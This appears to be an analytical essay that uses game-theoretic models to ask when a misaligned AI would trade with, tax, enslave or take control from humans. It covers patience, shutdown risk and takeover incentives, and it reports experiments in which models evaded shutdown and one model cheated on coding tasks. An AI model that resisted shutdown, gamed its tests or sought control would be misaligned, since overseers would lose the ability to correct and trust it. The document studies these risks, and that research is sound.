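Here δ measures the AI's patience between payment and delivery. At δ = 0.8, credit is worth 3.2 to the AI, so it pays. At δ = 0.7, credit is worth only 2.8, so the AI leaves people alone. Humans foresee this and produce no surplus until someone pays them. They either trade or live poorly, and either way they avoid the loss of 5 from a full theft.

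### Would the AI pay, and would humans deliver?

The threshold of 0.75 is probably too low. Thompson and Leeson discount the buyer's whole gain from trade, but a buyer who pays in advance bears the cost immediately and waits only for the goods. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and costs it 6, which gives the same gain of 4. Paying in advance is then better than ignoring humans when

10δ − 6 ≥ 3,

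so δ must be at least 0.9.

The AI must also expect humans to keep their side of the bargain, which they will do only if a raid would hurt them more than the work. Both models miss this condition because they leave out the work that a defaulter avoids. In them, people who take the payment and produce nothing get the same benefit as those who deliver, minus what they lose when the AI raids them, so humans always deliver. If the payment is 6, the later work reduces humans' payoff by 3 and a raid would reduce it by 2, then delivering is worth 6 − 3δ_h and defaulting is worth 6 − 2δ_h. Humans would default, and an AI that expected this would not pay.

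The AI also probably would not carry out the raid. In Thompson's own ranking, robbing people who have almost nothing is worse for the AI than ignoring them, because the raid would take energy and computing power that it could use elsewhere. If it can still ignore them after a default, its threat is not credible.

Leeson's traders had advantages they would have lacked in a single encounter. They returned over months or years to collect instalments, so they were in the village when a debt was due. They could also take things that people valued highly. One trader seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not pay. The debts also gave caravans a reason to protect the villagers from other caravans. These arrangements depended on repeated visits and harsh debt collection, which would not be available to an AI that appeared only once.

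Wealth that people already have creates a further problem, because humanity cannot turn its power stations and cities back into unmined ore when a dangerous AI appears. Leeson considers villages whose wealth was mostly in slaves and livestock, which they couldn't hide. If a raid on such a village yields W, traders pay on credit only when δ is above W/E, and the others rob the village instead of staying away. With W = 3.5 and E = 4, the threshold is 0.875. If W is above 4, every AI steals.

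These villages charged traders a tribute before allowing any exchange, which Leeson interprets as insurance. Patient traders paid it to get access to future goods, and their payments helped cover what impatient traders stole. But the tribute could not exceed δE − W, which is 0.3 when δ = 0.95, E = 4 and W = 3.5. If a quarter of visitors were raiders who each took 2 from the village, the three quarters who traded would each have to pay 0.25 × 2/0.75 ≈ 0.67 to cover the losses. The maximum tribute would cover less than half of that.

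### Why trade becomes more attractive in the second model

Thompson's two models rank the AI's options differently. In the dominant-AI model, trade is the worst option, worth 1 to the AI, while even robbing an impoverished population is worth 2. In the credit model, trade is worth 4, second only to stealing a large surplus, and robbing poor people is the worst option, worth 1. The difference matters because the AI pays in advance only if trade is worth more than ignoring people. If trade (E) were still worth 1 and ignoring people (I) were worth 3, the discount factor would have to reach 3/1, but it cannot exceed 1, so credit would never lead to trade.

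There may be a good reason for the change. A passing AI, like a caravan, might have to go out of its way to rob people who own little, while an AI that rules them already has collectors in place. That explains why robbing the poor becomes less attractive, but it doesn't explain why buying zinc becomes more attractive.

If the credit model's ranking is right, the dominant AI might also have more reason to trade. With E = 4, L = 1 and the other payoffs unchanged, the AI would still prefer taxing, which yields 6. But if people could commit to producing almost nothing after the AI took anything, it would trade whenever δ was at least (10 − 4)/(10 − 1) ≈ 0.67. They probably couldn't commit to this, since each person would do better to work and pay the tax than to keep up the strike.

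### Forced labour

Both models let people respond to theft by working less. An AI that can force people to work removes that protection. Thompson accepts that enslavement is possible and argues that it fits the first model. The AI would become a rational slave owner, providing food, healthcare and education when they raise long-run output and avoiding cruelty that lowers it.

Compulsion lets the AI take more. In the tax example, it takes only half because a higher rate would make people work less. Suppose that under compulsion they produce 80 whatever the AI takes, and that the AI spends 15 on keeping them alive and 10 on guarding them. It then gets 55 per period instead of 25. It still has a self-interested reason to keep them productive, but none to let them have more than that requires.

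Whether forced labour is profitable therefore depends heavily on the cost of guarding. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers seldom kept slaves because a captive produced too little beyond his own food to cover the cost of guarding him. If AI makes surveillance cheap, forced labour could become profitable where it wasn't before. Work that requires initiative is harder to compel than digging, so an AI that wanted good engineering from humans might still have to give them some reward.

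Rubber provides a historical test. In the villages Leeson describes, people left rubber in the forest until someone paid them. In the Congo Free State, another part of central Africa, Leopold II of Belgium granted private companies the right to extract it. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) compares places on either side of the concession borders and shows that people in the former concessions still have less education, less wealth and worse health.

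The companies and their militias forced people to gather rubber as a tax and used severe violence to punish those who missed their quotas. Lowes and Montero cite historians' estimate that about 10 million people, roughly half of the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920. People could not protect themselves by refusing to collect rubber, because the companies had enough armed men to force them.

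The case also counts against the first model, because these companies had their own territories and should have had some stake in keeping the population alive. Soaring rubber prices may have made immediate extraction more valuable than a healthy workforce later, raising S relative to K. If so, a sudden increase in its need for resources could make a previously restrained AI ruler dangerous.

An AI with only one brief opportunity would find it harder to supervise forced labour, so enslavement is less of a problem for the credit model. But it might still carry people off, as slavers did, or threaten to return.

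### Must three safeguards fail at once?

Thompson concludes that full predation, in which the AI takes everything, occurs only if the AI is impatient and humans can neither credibly punish it nor leave. Any one of sanctions, exit or patience is enough to prevent this if it is strong enough. In his credit model, even an impatient AI ignores people who have nothing worth stealing.

The claim concerns only full predation and is compatible with slavery and permanent taxation. It assumes that the AI wants something humans produce, and that output falls after a theft and stays low. If a robbed or enslaved population produced as much as a taxed one, L would equal K and no amount of patience would restrain the AI.

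Thompson argues that human output would matter even to an AI that was better at everything. The AI's computing power might be more valuable in other uses, so it could leave work such as zinc production to humans. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a buyer will pay only if it can't get the same good more cheaply elsewhere. This objection becomes a serious problem for these models once machines can replace human workers.

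Requiring three failures is less reassuring if they are linked, and an AI strong enough to ignore sanctions may also be strong enough to close the borders. If each failure had an independent 20% chance of happening, the chance of all three would be 0.2³ = 0.8%. If the first two always happened together and the third remained independent, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, five times as high.

The option to leave can also weaken another safeguard, the AI's interest in its territory's future. People can flee only if rival AIs exist, and those rivals might try to conquer the territory people are fleeing. Olson observes that when war makes a ruler unsure which lands he will keep, his horizon for each of them shortens, even if he expects to go on ruling somewhere. An AI that might lose its territory next year has less reason to preserve anything there for later.

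## Does a more patient AI cooperate more?

Most of Thompson's reasons for hope depend on the AI being patient. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so most of its existence lies in the future. Saklakov (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about patience in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, a misaligned AI that cares about the distant future is the most likely to seize control from humans.

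Thompson's point about lifespan supports only part of the claim. Backups raise an AI's chance of surviving to the next period, but an AI that could run for centuries might still want only to maximise this week's output.

### A model in which patience leads to takeover

In Saklakov's model, an AI earns a fixed reward each period, set here at 1. In every period, humans shut it down with probability p, even if it has behaved well. The AI can accept this risk or confront humans. A confrontation always succeeds and permanently removes the risk, but the AI loses X once and earns no reward in the period when it acts.

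An AI that never confronts humans gets 1 now and is still running next period with probability 1 − p. Its future rewards therefore shrink by a factor of δ(1 − p) per period, and cooperation is worth

1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

Confronting humans immediately is worth

δ/(1 − δ) − X.

The odds and the cost never change, so the AI gains nothing by waiting. It confronts humans at once or not at all.

Suppose first that X = 0. Confrontation is better when

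δ/(1 − δ) > 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives

δ − δ²(1 − p) > 1 − δ,

so (1 − p)δ² − 2δ + 1 < 0. The left-hand side equals zero at δ = (1 ± √p)/(1 − p). The larger root is above 1, which leaves

δ > (1 − √p)/(1 − p).

With a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the threshold is 0.9/0.99 ≈ 0.91.

If confrontation has a cost, the most the AI would pay is the difference between the two streams of reward:

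X = δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

At δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 periods of reward to escape a 1% risk. The table shows how quickly this amount grows with patience when p = 0.01.

| δ | Value of cooperating | Value of control, before the cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | none |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 |
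| 0.99 | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 908 |

An AI that faces a 1% risk in every period can expect about 100 periods of reward, so cooperation is never worth more than that to it, however patient it is. The value of control, however, can grow without limit as the AI becomes more patient.

Saklakov then lets humans respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down first. A peaceful equilibrium can exist if the AI would lose by confronting humans, but not if it would gain or break even, because humans who know this have reason to act first.

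These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the AI is certain to win. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, an AI with δ = 0.99 would need at least a 51% chance of success (50.25/99) to make a free attempt worthwhile. The results also assume that the AI earns as much after a takeover as before, so it loses nothing when trade with humans ends. The 0.91 threshold exists only because confrontation uses up one period's reward. Without that loss, a free takeover would be worthwhile for every AI with any interest in the future.

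The most important assumption is that the risk of shutdown does not depend on conduct. Humans are as likely to shut down an AI that has served them well for years as one that has just robbed them, so they can't deter it with threats or reassure it with promises. If p were 0, cooperation would be worth 1/(1 − δ), which is always 1 + X more than confrontation, so no AI would confront humans, however patient it was.

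Saklakov also claims that a misaligned AI will almost always seek control, whatever its goals. He bases this on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. But that reason can be outweighed. In one of Saklakov's own examples, with δ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and a cost of 5, the AI does better by accepting the risk of shutdown.

### When patience helps and when it hurts

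A model that combines features of both papers shows why they disagree. Suppose that cooperation pays the AI 6 per period, instead of the 1 from trade in the running example, and that humans shut down a cooperative AI with probability p. The AI can try to seize power instead. Half the time it succeeds and gets 10 per period for ever, and otherwise it gets nothing. Cooperation is worth 6/(1 − δ(1 − p)), and an attempt to seize power is worth

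0.5 × 10/(1 − δ) = 5/(1 − δ).

When p = 0, the comparison is between 6/(1 − δ) and 5/(1 − δ), so the AI cooperates at every δ. When p = 0.01, it cooperates if

6/(1 − 0.99δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ).

Multiplying out gives 6 − 6δ ≥ 5 − 4.95δ, or 1 ≥ 1.05δ, so the AI cooperates only if δ is at most about 0.952. An AI with δ = 0.9 cooperates, while a more patient one with δ = 0.99 tries to seize power.

Now add the kind of theft in Thompson's game, which pays 10 once and 2 in each later period. A theft leaves humans able to shut the AI down, so the 1% risk remains. Theft is worth

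10 + 2 × 0.99δ/(1 − 0.99δ).

By the same calculation as for skimming, it is better than cooperation when 0.99δ is below 0.5, or δ is below about 0.505.

| δ | Cooperate | Steal | Try to seize power | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 | steal |
| 0.9 | 55.0 | 26.3 | 50 | cooperate |
| 0.99 | 301.5 | 108.5 | 500 | seize power |

More patience therefore makes this AI safer up to a point and more dangerous beyond it. A very patient AI cares mostly about its payoffs in the distant future. Theft gives it 2 per period in the long run, so patience deters theft. But a cooperative AI can expect humans to shut it down eventually, leaving it with nothing from then on, whereas trying to seize power yields an average of 5 per period forever. Patience restrains an AI when only defection leads to punishment and the AI cannot escape punishment by defecting.

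The range of δ in which the AI cooperates narrows as p rises. The lower limit is 0.5/(1 − p), and repeating the earlier calculation for any p gives an upper limit of 1/(1 + 5p). At p = 0.1, the AI cooperates only if δ is between 0.56 and 0.67. The two limits meet when 1 + 5p = 2(1 − p), or p = 1/7. If humans shut down well-behaved AIs more often than that, the AI won't cooperate, however patient it is.

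Humans can widen the range by making good behaviour safer, which means lowering p. An AI with δ = 0.99 cooperates if p is below about 0.002, and one with δ = 0.999 if p is below about 0.0002. These thresholds are hard to meet because humans sometimes have to shut down an AI when they cannot tell whether it is behaving well. Lowering p also does not deter an AI that is strong enough. An attempt to seize power that succeeded 70% of the time would be worth 7 per period on average, so the AI would make it even at p = 0. The next section covers the further problems raised by an AI whose odds improve with time.

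Some risks, such as a hardware failure that nobody could repair, would end the AI's payoffs whatever it did. A 1% risk of this kind lowers the value of both options by the same factor, to 6/(1 − 0.99δ) and 5/(1 − 0.99δ), so the AI still cooperates at every δ. A patient AI's reason to attempt a takeover comes from the risks that a takeover would remove.

### The case for short-sighted AI

If patience can motivate a takeover, developers might try to build AIs that care little about the future. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers this as a response to the problem of designing an AI that pursues its goals competently but shuts down when humans press a button, without trying to influence whether they press it. He proves that the more patient an AI is, the more it will sacrifice to influence the button. The proof assumes that the AI can compare any two outcomes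 and that its preferences are consistent.

In Thornley's example, an AI wants to discover facts. To be of much use, it should at least prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. But if humans plan to shut it down tomorrow, the same preference leads it to give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. It would give up more if it expected to find 101 facts on every later day. Preventing the shutdown would then be worth 101δ/(1 − δ) facts today, where δ is the AI's discount factor. That is 101 facts at δ = 0.5 and 9,999 at δ = 0.99.

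Developers could make an AI less patient by rewarding later results less during training. Thornley thinks this is promising but points out that it also makes the AI less useful. Even a slightly patient AI will give up something to stay on, so humans would have to make sure that it always lost more than that by interfering with the shutdown button.

Another approach is to train the AI to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, whatever it would gain. David Thorstad, who criticizes Thornley's argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), gives the example of a dog that drops something disgusting when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad therefore doubts that ordinary assumptions about goals imply that an AI will resist shutdown when it matters most. Thornley worries that training might teach an AI to avoid only the kinds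 of interference it encountered in training. A patient AI would have more reason to look for other kinds.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a different case for short-sighted AI. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he argues that training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely that the AI will behave well in training in order to gain power later. He also thinks that much of the research needed to make AI safe could come from AIs without such goals. They could look for bugs in code, run short experiments or write papers for humans to check.

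Short-sighted AIs might even help with long projects. Suppose someone wants to earn a billion dollars legally within a year but does not know how. An AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still help plan the year, provided the person can recognise a good suggestion, and the AI would have no stake in the plan's outcome. If the AI learned to mislead its user, Carlsmith expects it to produce attractive plans that do not work, rather than plans for a takeover.

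Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard for humans to check, and that developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could also turn a capable short-sighted AI into a long-term planner fairly easily. And a company that wants high profits next year has reason to train an AI to pursue them, so he expects that people may build long-term planners anyway.

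In the 2026 revision of his paper, Thompson objects that short-sighted AI could backfire. A short-sighted AI powerful enough to take what it likes would have no reason to leave people anything for next year. In the table above, this is the AI with δ = 0.3, which steals.

This objection is strongest for an AI that is already too strong to punish. Carlsmith and Thornley mainly discuss an earlier stage, when an AI must give something up now to gain power later. A short-sighted AI has little reason to do so. It also responds to immediate punishment, though it may ignore a sanction that comes years later. Short-sightedness is therefore safest when humans can respond quickly and the AI can reach little worth stealing. But Thompson's objection would apply if humans gave a short-sighted AI great power themselves, for example by putting it in charge of mines and power stations.

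The two sides also mean different things by "short-sighted". Thompson's impatient AI wants as much zinc as it can get right now. Carlsmith's AI wants a good rating for its latest answer, and stealing zinc would not help it get one. Carlsmith's AI becomes dangerous if it can take control of the rating process, but he excludes that possibility from his example.

An AI can also be made indifferent to shutdown without being impatient. Thornley later proposed an AI that has preferences only between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, one of the designs that Thompson says could backfire. Such an AI could plan far ahead but would not give anything up to run for longer. In Saklakov's model it would never confront humans, because for any given shutdown date, it would only lose a period's reward and incur the cost X by doing so. It could still value a territory's future output, so Thompson's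 objection applies less clearly to it. Thorstad argues that designs intended to solve the shutdown problem make AIs perform considerably worse, which would discourage companies from using them.

### What determines an AI's patience?

Developers can influence an AI's patience through training, but not reliably. They can discount later rewards or limit training to short tasks, but the AI may still learn longer-term goals. Carlsmith points out that ordinary safety training already encourages concern for the future. For example, developers want a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

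Expecting to be replaced soon can also make a weak AI act impatiently and give a stronger one a reason to rebel. Suppose a company replaces its AI with probability 0.1 per month, and the AI cares about its own operation and values later months as much as the present one. If the AI could not prevent its replacement, it would act as if its monthly δ were 0.9. If it could prevent replacement by seizing power, the 10% would instead count as background shutdown risk, p. In the combined model, an AI with δ = 0.99 and p = 0.1 would try to seize power.

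An AI may care more about its goal than about its own survival. It would then lose little by being retired if its successor pursued the same goal equally well. Suppose that p = 0.01 and that the AI thinks there is an 80% chance of such a successor. The risk that matters to it falls to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, and the highest δ at which it cooperates rises from 0.952 to 0.990. But people who replace a misaligned AI will usually want its successor to have different goals, so this argument gives the least reassurance about misaligned AIs, which people have the most reason to worry about.

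Experiments offer some evidence about what current models try to protect. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

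In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them. The resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained more clearly how to comply. The first result fits an AI that wants the work done and doesn't mind who does it. But both explanations also made the request clearer, and that alone may explain the change.

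*ShutdownMod* (2026) also suggests that models may be protecting the task. It turns records of AI agents at work into tests by inserting a request to shut down. The reasons agents gave for refusing include prioritizing their current task. An AI that cares only about its current task has a horizon that ends with the task, so it has little reason to seize permanent control. But the prospect of losing business next year would not restrain it either.

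### Measuring time preference in language models

Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The Kirby questionnaire contains 27 such choices and summarises the answers as a daily discount rate, k. A sum A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Ozer and Nti (2026) gave the questionnaire to seven recent models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, and the models' median k ranged from 0.0003 to 0.006. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people.

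| | Daily rate k | Value of $100 in 30 days | Value of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient model | 0.0003 | $99 | $90 |
| Least patient model | 0.006 | $85 | $31 |
| People | 0.013 | $72 | $17 |

If a period lasts a year, the models' discount factors for the first year range from 0.31 to 0.90. Some are below and some are above 0.5, the value at which Thompson's AI stops stealing in the running example. All are below 0.952, the value at which the AI in the combined model starts to seize power.

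However, a single δ may be the wrong way to describe an AI's patience. The Kirby formula is hyperbolic, so the discount from one year to the next gets smaller the further away both years are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested AI models on delays of up to five years and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices. As the AI models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better, while the constant discounting used in repeated-game models fitted worse.

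Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. With k = 0.006, an AI prefers 10 now to 15 in a year, because the 15 is worth only 4.7 today. But it prefers 15 in six years to 10 in five. It could therefore plan to show restraint in five years but steal when the time came.

Hyperbolic discounting also changes the value of the distant future. An endless stream of payoffs has a finite value under a constant δ below 1, but under hyperbolic discounting the total value of receiving 1 per year grows without limit. Taken literally, this means an AI facing any constant background risk would prefer an even chance of permanent control to cooperation, because the risk keeps the value of cooperation finite. No experiment has tested models over delays long enough to show whether their discounting remains hyperbolic that far into the future.

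Other results cast doubt on whether models have a stable time preference. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested did not respond to longer waits and larger rewards as consistently as discounting requires. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, payments in six months and in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. It chose the later payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several larger models from leading companies chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

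Wording also has a large effect. When Ozer and Nti told models in a new conversation that they were under pressure, k rose 2.8-fold on average, though it did not change for three of the seven models. When they added the same sentence after the models had already answered once, k rose 12.6-fold. For the least patient model in the table, that rise would cut the present value of $100 received in 30 days from $85 to $31. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models were mostly treating the repeated question as a request for different answers.

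A cue can also make models more patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models built for reasoning chose later rewards when prompts emphasised the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which raised the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold.

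Developers may thus be able to set an AI's patience rather than guess it, but so may whoever writes its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) told bargaining agents their discount factors in the prompt, and separated this prompted patience from the real cost of delay to the business an agent represents. An operator could therefore make an agent act more patiently than the operator is, perhaps to get a better price. A trading partner who relied on that patience to keep the agent honest could be cheated if the operator later changed the prompt.

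All these tests involve money that the model will never receive, and a model's answers can differ greatly from its behavior. Ozer and Nti also gave models 200 written dilemmas in which they could take an improper shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly.

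## Do the results hold once an AI no longer needs humans?

In Thompson's model, a patient AI avoids theft only because people leave or produce less afterward, which lowers its later income. If machines could do the same work, the AI would lose less by stealing. Thompson assumes that L, the AI's payoff in each period after a theft, stays below K, its payoff from taxing. Automation could raise L enough to break this assumption.

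Suppose that a productive population yields 10 per period and that, after a theft, the AI can still produce a fraction θ of this by itself, so L = 10θ. The fraction θ measures the AI's independence. At 0 it can produce nothing without humans, and at 1 it does just as well alone. With S = 10 and K = 6, the AI taxes instead of stealing when

δ ≥ (S − K)/(S − L) = 4/(10 − 10θ).

| Independence θ | Payoff after a theft (L) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
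|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 6 | none below 1 |

At θ = 0.6, the AI earns as much alone as it does by taxing, so patience cannot restrain it. Thompson claims that three safeguards must fail before an AI takes everything, but this is less reassuring here because automation has already removed one of them.

The condition also limits how much the AI will leave to people. In the example it takes 6 out of 10, so they keep a share of 0.4. If they keep a share x instead, taxing is at least as good as stealing when

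10(1 − x)/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 10δθ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and dividing by 10 gives 1 − x ≥ 1 − δ + δθ, so

x ≤ δ(1 − θ).

An AI with δ = 0.9 would leave people up to 0.45 of output at θ = 0.5, but only 0.09 at θ = 0.9. Even an extremely patient AI would leave no more than 1 − θ, the fraction of output that depends on people.

### How much the AI would pay for human help

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, finds the same limit using a bargaining model without repeated play. Mohseni asks whether mutual dependence would leave humans better off than they were before AI. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Some economists and technology executives hope for a lasting one between humans and AI because they expect AI to keep needing people.

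In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and an AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to maintain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of its full output. Its output also depends on its capability κ, the amount it can produce from each unit of resources.

An AI that cares nothing for humans compares two outcomes. If it pays humans a share x, its output is κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, its output is κθ. It pays only when

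κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

An AI's capability doesn't affect the share it will give up, because an AI that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with and without human help.

Humans need a share x_h to be as well off as before AI. Mohseni sets their payoff at 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s was 1 and humans had all the resources, so their payoff was 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. If AI raises s to 3, they need only a third of the resources to match this, so x_h = 1/3. Exchange can then make both sides better off only if

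θ < 1 − x_h = 2/3.

At θ = 0.5, a human share of 0.4 works. The AI produces 0.6κ instead of 0.5κ, and the human payoff is 0.70. At θ = 0.8, the AI would leave humans at most 0.2, which gives them 0.45. (The share that keeps human labour going must also be below 1 − θ, but in Mohseni's examples it is only 0.05.)

Capability still matters indirectly. A more capable AI can probably replace more human work, which raises θ. It may also make human resources more productive, which lowers x_h. If s rose to 10, humans would need only a tenth of the resources, and exchange could work until θ reached 0.9. But at θ = 1 the AI would give humans nothing in return, so exchange would fail however little they needed. Mohseni assumes that θ rises with capability but accepts that it might not, since new kinds of human work could keep appearing.

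### Who gets the gains

The deal that humans and an AI reach may not leave both better off, even when such a deal is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and for humans that may be less than they had before AI. They could lose resources in a fight, or the AI could outbid them for land and energy. If a breakdown would halve the human payoff to 0.32, humans would accept any offer above that. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer little more, even if it depended on them completely. Mohseni counts patience among the sources of bargaining power, so the patience that keeps Thompson's AI from stealing could also help it get better terms.

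In one example, Mohseni lets the AI's independence, its bargaining power and what humans would lose if talks failed all rise together. With x_h = 1/3, exchange stops making humans better off when θ is about 0.34, well before the limit of 0.67. Across 16,384 other combinations of values, a deal that would benefit both sides exists in 62% of cases, but bargaining produces such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

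Competition between AIs for human partners raises the human share, but never above 1 − θ. At θ = 0.9, humans would get at most a tenth of the resources, even in a bidding war. The refuges in Thompson's game have the same limit, since a rival AI has little reason to attract people whose work it doesn't need.

Competition between humans lowers their share. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, each undercuts the others until the winner gets no more than it would have without a deal. Humans keep their leverage only if the AI has no other supplier, as when a single group controls the supply of advanced chips. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls such a supply and stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a good deal at θ = 0.5. The gap comes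 from the assumption that everyone else bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

### What comparative advantage protects

Thompson expects human output to matter even to an AI that is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would to do it. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, makes the same case for human jobs. In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour, a fifth of what the AI would. The human still sees the patient, because using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. Smith argues that cheaper computing would not change this, because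 a richer economy would also find more valuable uses for it.

The argument requires a limit on AI that does not also limit humans. Computing power qualifies because human brains don't run on chips, but energy doesn't, since both humans and AIs need it. If the owners of AI could always turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. Smith compares this to what happened to horses. They could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but the land and human effort used to keep them had become worth more in other uses.

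Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips will limit computing power more than energy will, and most governments would step in before people starved. In his 2026 repost of the essay, he presents it as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. Such limits could work while humans own the AIs and governments can control them, but would not restrain Thompson's AI, which is stronger than any government.

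People could also keep earning good wages while losing most of their leverage. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. AIs end up doing every essential task, even those in which people have a comparative advantage, because the supply of human labour is fixed and essential tasks left entirely to people would hold back growth. People may still work alongside AIs on some of these tasks, but a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

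Suppose replacing 100 workers would take 1,000 units of computing power. If the economy already has 1,000 units, workers get half of all income. If it has 99,000 units, they get 1%, though each worker's wage is the same. In this example, the AIs would also lose 1% of output by doing without people, so θ = 0.99.

Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. But he assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If land or energy were scarce too, wages might not buy what people need. He also assumes that workers sell their labour in a competitive market, where nobody can take what they own by force.

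In *The Sun is big*, Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage fails once an AI no longer needs humans. The theory shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. When Europeans reached the Americas, they could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

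Suppose a valley is worth 10 per period to an AI as a solar farm, and the people who live there could make goods worth 6 to it. The AI would gain by clearing the valley, even though the residents may well have a comparative advantage in making those goods.

In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1. For humans to do better than before AI, 1 − θ must be larger than x_h. Smith's doctor example therefore shows that human work can have some value to an AI, but not whether that value covers the land, food and energy people need.

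Thompson and Mohseni can both be right, because Thompson asks whether the AI takes everything and Mohseni asks whether humans end up better off than before AI. At θ = 0.8, a patient AI might leave people 0.15 of all resources. They would survive and keep working, so Thompson's catastrophe would not happen, but their payoff would be 0.36, compared with 0.63 before AI. At θ = 1, in both models, an AI that wants human resources has no reason of its own to leave people anything.

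### What could protect humans at full independence

Mohseni gives a biological example of what can happen when the stronger partner stops needing the weaker one. Mitochondria have lived inside most complex cells for a very long time, supplying them with energy. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential part of its work.

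Humans who add nothing to an AI's output might still be able to damage it. Let c be the cost they can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help. (This is separate from C, the cost that humans bear when they punish an AI.) Refusing a deal now leaves the AI with θ − c instead of θ, so it accepts any human share

x < 1 − θ + c.

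At θ = 1 the condition becomes x < c, so humans can be as well off as before AI only if c alone is larger than x_h. With x_h = 1/3, a c of 0.4 is enough, because the AI could leave humans 0.35 and keep 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 it would have after a conflict. If c is 0.2, the AI will leave them at most 0.2.

Capability matters because c is a fraction of the AI's output. If humans could destroy 40 units of output, c would be 0.4 for an AI that produces 100 units and 0.04 for one that produces 1,000. The model also assumes that humans will do this damage if bargaining fails, but human leaders might be unwilling to carry out a threat that would hurt their own people. An AI that shares resources only to avoid damage would do better without humans, so it has a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

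The other protection is an AI that cares about people, which Thompson rules out by assumption. Mohseni gives the AI a weight α on the human payoff and 1 − α on its own output, and calls α its alignment. If the AI is fully independent, humans cannot harm it and it has nearly all the bargaining power, they end up better off than before AI only when

α > κ/(κ + m),

where m is how fast the human payoff rises with extra resources at the share x_h. With s = 10, m is 10/e ≈ 3.7. At κ = 10, α must be above 0.73, and at κ = 1,000 it must be above 0.996. But if s rose as fast as κ, the threshold would stay at 0.73. The AI therefore needs near-perfect alignment only if extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals and accepts that it may be false. The figures also depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

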